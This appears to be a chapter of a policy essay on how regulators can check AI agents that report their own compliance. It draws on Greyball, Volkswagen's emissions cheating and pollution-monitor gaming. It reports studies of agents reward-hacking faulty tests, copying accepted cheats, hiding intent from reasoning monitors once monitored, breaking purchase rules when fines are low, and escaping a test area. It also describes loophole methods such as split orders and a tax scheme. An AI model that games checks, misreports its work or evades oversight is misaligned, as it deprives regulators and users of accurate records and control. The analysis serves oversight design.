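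### A false map for inspectors

In December 2014 Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. City inspectors opened the app and tried to order cars so they could penalise the drivers. Uber used a program called Greyball to stop them. It tagged accounts that probably belonged to officials, using clues such as someone repeatedly opening the app near government offices or paying with a card from a police credit union. Tagged users saw a map with imaginary cars or none, and couldn't get a ride.

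The New York Times revealed Uber's Greyball program in March 2017. Portland's investigation found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from inspectors. Uber said it also used Greyball to protect drivers from people who might harm them, and promised to stop using it against local regulators.

Greyball worked only because Uber could tell inspectors from customers, which took some investigation. A compliance interface would make it trivial to tell them apart, because the regulator's requests have to identify the regulator. A dishonest operator could keep one set of records for its business and generate another for the authorities. LADOT's rule that every taxi trip must have one start and one end wouldn't expose the false records, since software that invents trips can give each one a start and an end. To detect this, an inspector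 would have to pose as an ordinary customer, using an account that the operator couldn't recognise as the regulator's.

An operator can also mislead a regulator by leaving gaps in otherwise accurate records. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence that pollution monitors shut down strategically where authorities monitor themselves. Each reading may be correct, but the average understates pollution because high-pollution days are missing. A regulator's software should therefore treat missing data as a reason to investigate. Equipment also breaks down for innocent reasons, so many of these investigations would find nothing.

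### Clean on the day of the test

Laboratory tests accurately measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the cars behaved differently in normal use. Their engine software detected a test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

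Polluters can also respond to a monitoring schedule. The EPA requires American counties to keep fine particles in the air below a set level, but measuring them is labor-intensive, so many sites do it only every sixth day. The agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites on all six days of the cycle. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so a regular dip in pollution on the measured day would suggest that someone was responding to the schedule.

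The satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution on measured days than on the others, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. On measured days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less.

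These results are more convincing because sites that measured every day had no such gap, and the gap around other sites disappeared when their monitors were retired. Zou can't show which factories or officials were responsible in each place, and the average gap of 1.6% is small. But the larger gap near the limit is worrying, because readings there decide whether a county faces penalties.

Zou's study supports one of the main arguments for a compliance interface. A continuous data feed has no unmeasured days, so an operator can't save its violations for them. But a continuous feed from the test laboratory wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because the software responded to the type of driving, not the date. An AI agent that recognises a safety test could behave the same way, so a regulator has to observe some ordinary use to know how agents behave in it.

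### Lawful steps to a forbidden result

Suppose the $200 approval limit applies to each order, and a user asks an agent for a camera kit that costs $570. The agent orders the camera for $195, the lens for $190, and a tripod and bag for $185. Its log is complete and accurate, and the official code returns "no approval needed" for each order, yet the agent has spent $570 of the user's money without asking.

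The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro expects machines to become very good at finding loopholes in rules. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) argues that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them can find loopholes before lawyers do. The essay begins in a Yale class on model checkers, which search the states a program can reach for one that breaks a stated condition. Microsoft used them to find faults in the drivers that made Windows crash.

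For the approval rule, the checker starts with a user who has spent nothing. The user can place an order, split it or ask for approval, and the condition is that nobody spends more than $200 on one task without approval. The checker tries sequences of these actions and soon finds three orders, each under $200, that together exceed the limit without approval. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a similar approach for tax, in which researchers translate the law into a formal language and give it to a planning tool.

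This method's weakness is that someone has to write down the condition. The checker found the split order because "on one task" was in the condition, but not in the rule. If the legislature never worked out what it wanted to prevent, the checker has no condition to test. Translating the law is also expensive.

Language models can search the text of a law for loopholes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known US schemes for reducing tax, giving them only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. Because tax lawyers' time is expensive, an expert graded only one answer per model for each scheme, 72 in total. Eighteen answers described a scheme that would work, and one of those schemes appeared to be new.

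The new scheme uses a shared investment fund that makes two opposite bets. Say the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer $90 of the loss. The other investors then put in more money, reducing the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, the taxpayer receives only $10 of the gain. The taxpayer can now claim a net loss of $80, although the fund has lost nothing.

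OpenAI's o1-preview, which produced this scheme, dates from 2024, and newer models are far stronger. But most of the schemes failed, and the models were poor at recognising failures. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of 36 known schemes so that it could no longer work, Claude 4 still judged 20 of the altered versions viable. They gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the US tax agency but published only five, because the same tool can help a tax authority close loopholes and a taxpayer use them.

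Training can make a model more likely to find loopholes, even if no one asks it to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later corrections removed. They trained an open-weight model to write plans that scored well under each set of rules, for example by increasing engagement on social media. It rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that lawmakers had later closed. The untrained model found 54% when it generated many plans, so training added only about seven percentage points. Another language model simulated the plans' consequences, so the experiment can't show that the plans would work in real institutions.

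The search has since moved from simulations to laws in force. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation, such as a definition slightly too narrow for the duties that relied on it. The best model of the time found 10% of them. *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (Ringe and Folkerts, October 2026) reported that language models had found previously unrecorded flaws in German regulations. Germany's constitution requires a regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and provisions without a cited basis are void. One of the paper's examples is a rule, in force since August, that makes certain documents about occupational diseases confidential.

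The security expert Bruce Schneier considers such discoveries an early sign of what is coming (Schneier, 2026, *AIs Hacking the Law*). Ringe and Folkerts note that courts block most exploits by interpreting the law sensibly. A compliance interface would remove some of that protection because its software returns a result before a judge sees the case. With the German rule, it could also make the opposite mistake and keep enforcing a void provision.

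### Do agents cheat without being told to?

Uber's managers and Volkswagen's engineers acted deliberately, but an AI agent may game a check without being told to, because the rule keeps it from finishing its task. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which tests whether agents respect US copyright law in commercial work, warns that they tend to put finishing the task above legal limits. Researchers have more evidence of agents cheating on tests of their work, which is related to breaking the law but not the same.

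*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer just to pass.

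Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid found that the increase came from a single sentence that only the teams were given. It told agents that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. In later rounds, when agents could see their teammates' submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

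Rejecting or reversing a cheat helped less than a regulator would hope:

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked "accepted" | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

Warnings worked well only if they came before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked "accepted". Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it.

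The results varied widely between models. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The task was also unusually tempting because every honest solution failed. The rule was an instruction about code, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a statute.

The result still suggests that automatic receipts could encourage cheating. If an operator's agents share a log and the regulator's software accepts one false report, the other agents may treat that acceptance as permission. Replying "received" instead of "accepted" might help, but probably not much. When Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence explaining how acceptance worked, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 with the labels.

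Punishing agents for admitting a shortcut can teach them to hide it. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. Once the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. The experiment had nothing to do with law, but an operator that trained its agents to produce logs with no violations could get the same result. A regulator that fined companies for any violations recorded in their logs would encourage such training.

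A regulator with few inspectors might want to start with the operators whose agents run on the models that cheat most, but those models are hard to identify from a single test. Vaid tested three OpenAI models with and without one accepted cheat in the shared record. Without it, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 17% for gpt-5.6-terra and 44% for gpt-5.6-luna. With it, the rates rose to 86%, 58% and 96% respectively, so gpt-5.6-terra replaced gpt-4.1 as the model that cheated least. The setting may matter as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiment, but in a different experiment, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

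Agents have also broken limits outside such experiments: in summer 2026, a group of them left a restricted test area at OpenAI, as Lepore (2026) recounts in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a violation if breaking the rule doesn't pay on average. If the violator gains *g*, the regulator detects the violation with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, the condition is:

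*p × F ≥ g*

Suppose the gain is $10 and the regulator detects 2% of violations. The penalty must be at least $500, because 2% of $500 is $10.

If operators reported every violation honestly, the regulator would detect all of them and a $10 penalty would be enough to deter them. But an operator that breaks a rule on purpose can also leave the violation out of its report, and then only an independent check can reveal it. If the regulator audits 4% of actions, and an audit uncovers half of the hidden violations it examines, the chance of detection is 2%. A regulator that trusts its data feed may also decide it needs fewer inspectors, which lowers the chance further.

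| Operator's reports | Actions audited | Hidden violations an audit uncovers | Chance of detection | Minimum penalty for a $10 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None needed | None | 100% | $10 |
| False | 4% | Half | 2% | $500 |
| False | 1% | Half | 0.5% | $2,000 |
| False, and the operator recognises inspectors | 1% | One in ten | 0.1% | $10,000 |

A regulator can't simply keep raising the penalty. Legislatures set maximum fines, small companies go bankrupt before they pay, and few judges would impose $10,000 for a $10 violation that might have been an accident.

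Charging less for violations that operators report themselves is more promising. Say the regulator charges $1,000 for a hidden violation and finds 2% of them, so hiding one costs $20 on average. If a reported violation costs $15, an operator that has broken the rule by mistake saves money by reporting it, and one considering breaking it for a $10 gain would still lose money. LADOT's proposed penalty points for scooter companies were similar in that a company would have received none if it fixed a violation within an hour or two. The discount works only while the regulator keeps auditing. If the chance of detection fell to 0.5%, hiding the violation would cost $5 on average and operators would have no financial reason to report it.

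The calculation assumes that the violator weighs costs against benefits. Whether an AI agent does so can depend on the information in the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to buy toner for a company. Their instructions included a state rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

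When the rule mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. Okamoto and colleagues then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine only equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, breaking it was profitable on average. Seven of the twelve models complied less often, and Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%. The other five still obeyed every time.

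People sometimes comply less when a small penalty is introduced. In a study of Israeli day-care centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres began charging a small fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Some AI agents would likewise comply better if a regulator's machine-readable rules left out both the penalty and the audit rate than if they included a weak penalty.

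This is the most direct evidence on legal compliance, because the agents faced a stated regulation and a business reason to break it. However, it was a simulation, and the researchers tested mostly open-weight models rather than the leading commercial ones. Okamoto and colleagues put the request in what looked like an ordinary office chat so that the agents would be less likely to notice the test. In 96% of the violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it. Auditors could easily find such violations by reading that reasoning, unless the agents had been trained not to mention the rule.

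### Checks the operator doesn't control

**Independent sensors** help most when the operator can't predict or influence them, but they are expensive. According to the EPA figures that Zou cites, a particle-monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year to run every sixth day and $41,000 to run daily. Measuring every sixth day saved about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites. The satellite was a much cheaper check for a researcher who could use existing images, but it took only one picture a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and averaged pollution over squares ten kilometres wide.

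Sensor operators also have to be honest. In 2016 China moved control of air-quality data to outside operators from city governments, whose leaders were evaluated partly on environmental targets. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, which studies this change, notes that little is known about whether and how such outside operators can be compromised.

The nearest equivalent of a sensor for an AI agent is the server of whoever it deals with. A hospital, for example, can count the requests it receives from an agent without relying on the operator's reports, but it can't count what the agent did elsewhere.

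**Cross-checks with counterparties** work because most transactions leave a record on both sides. If an agent's operator reports a payment of $190 and the shop reports $240, software can detect the mismatch without determining which report is wrong. Tax authorities rely on this method. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income subject to little or no reporting by others. Withholding explains part of that difference, but the gap is still a strong reason not to rely on an operator's word.

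The shop has to store its records in a compatible format and send them to the regulator, which costs it money and exposes more information about its customers. Cross-checks also fail when both sides benefit from the violation. A shop that wants to sell a $570 camera kit will confirm the sale as three separate orders, and all the records will match.

Random audits can find violations that no sensor or counterparty records, but a small sample easily misses rare ones. If an agent breaks a rule once in every 1,000 actions, an auditor who examines 500 random actions has a 39% chance of seeing a violation. The auditor would need to examine about 3,000 actions to reach 95%, which would take 500 hours for one agent at ten minutes per action.

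AI reviewers can reduce the amount of checking that people have to do. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it infeasible to check every test transcript for cheating by hand, so it built a system that used language models to help search them. People then have to check the AI reviewers, which may make mistakes similar to those of the agents they review.

Audits should also be hard to predict. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because a random one would have cost more to administer, which led to the gap that Zou found. Sending software a random date costs almost nothing, so that reason for a fixed calendar doesn't apply to an interface.

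Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator that lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors should expect similar misreporting.

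Signed logs are the cheapest of these checks. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so deleting or altering an entry later breaks the chain. If the operator sends the latest code to the regulator every few minutes, it can't secretly rewrite earlier entries after an accident.

A signed log can still be false when it is signed. Volkswagen's laboratory results would have passed any signature test, because the engines did run clean in the laboratory. An agent's log can also omit actions that didn't pass through the logging software. Signatures are much more useful when the log can be compared with a counterparty's records, because an operator that has already signed its account can't change it after learning what the counterparty reported.

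### Closing the loophole

None of these checks would catch the agent that splits its camera order, because it conceals nothing. The legislature has to change the rule, perhaps by requiring approval once spending on the same task reaches $200 within 24 hours. But the agent can then order the tripod the next day. If the legislature extends the period to a week, users will have to approve ordinary groceries, and operators will argue about whether a camera and a tripod are one task.

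Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they closed loopholes during training. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a rule banning it, and the model moved on to subtler ones. Patches written by language models often blocked a particular trick but left the underlying weakness in place. The simulation updated its rules after every round of training. A real legislature would be at a greater disadvantage because it moves more slowly; Los Angeles, for example, took two years to change its scooter fees.

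Before publishing a coded rule, regulators could use models to search for loopholes, then close the ones that are easiest to exploit, much as software companies pay researchers to attack a product before criminals do. Regulators would pay mostly for computing time and for lawyers to judge the results, since many of the suggested loopholes won't work. The search will miss loopholes that only later, stronger models can find.

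Another answer, used in tax law, is to back the rules with a standard. Many countries let the authorities ignore a transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax. An equivalent for agents might forbid dividing a purchase to avoid asking for approval. Software can't apply that test reliably, because it depends on why the agent placed separate orders, and a vague standard brings back the disagreements that coding was meant to remove. But a regulator or court can use the standard against a trick nobody foresaw. The interface could flag three orders from the same shop within an hour, and a person could ask the operator to explain them.
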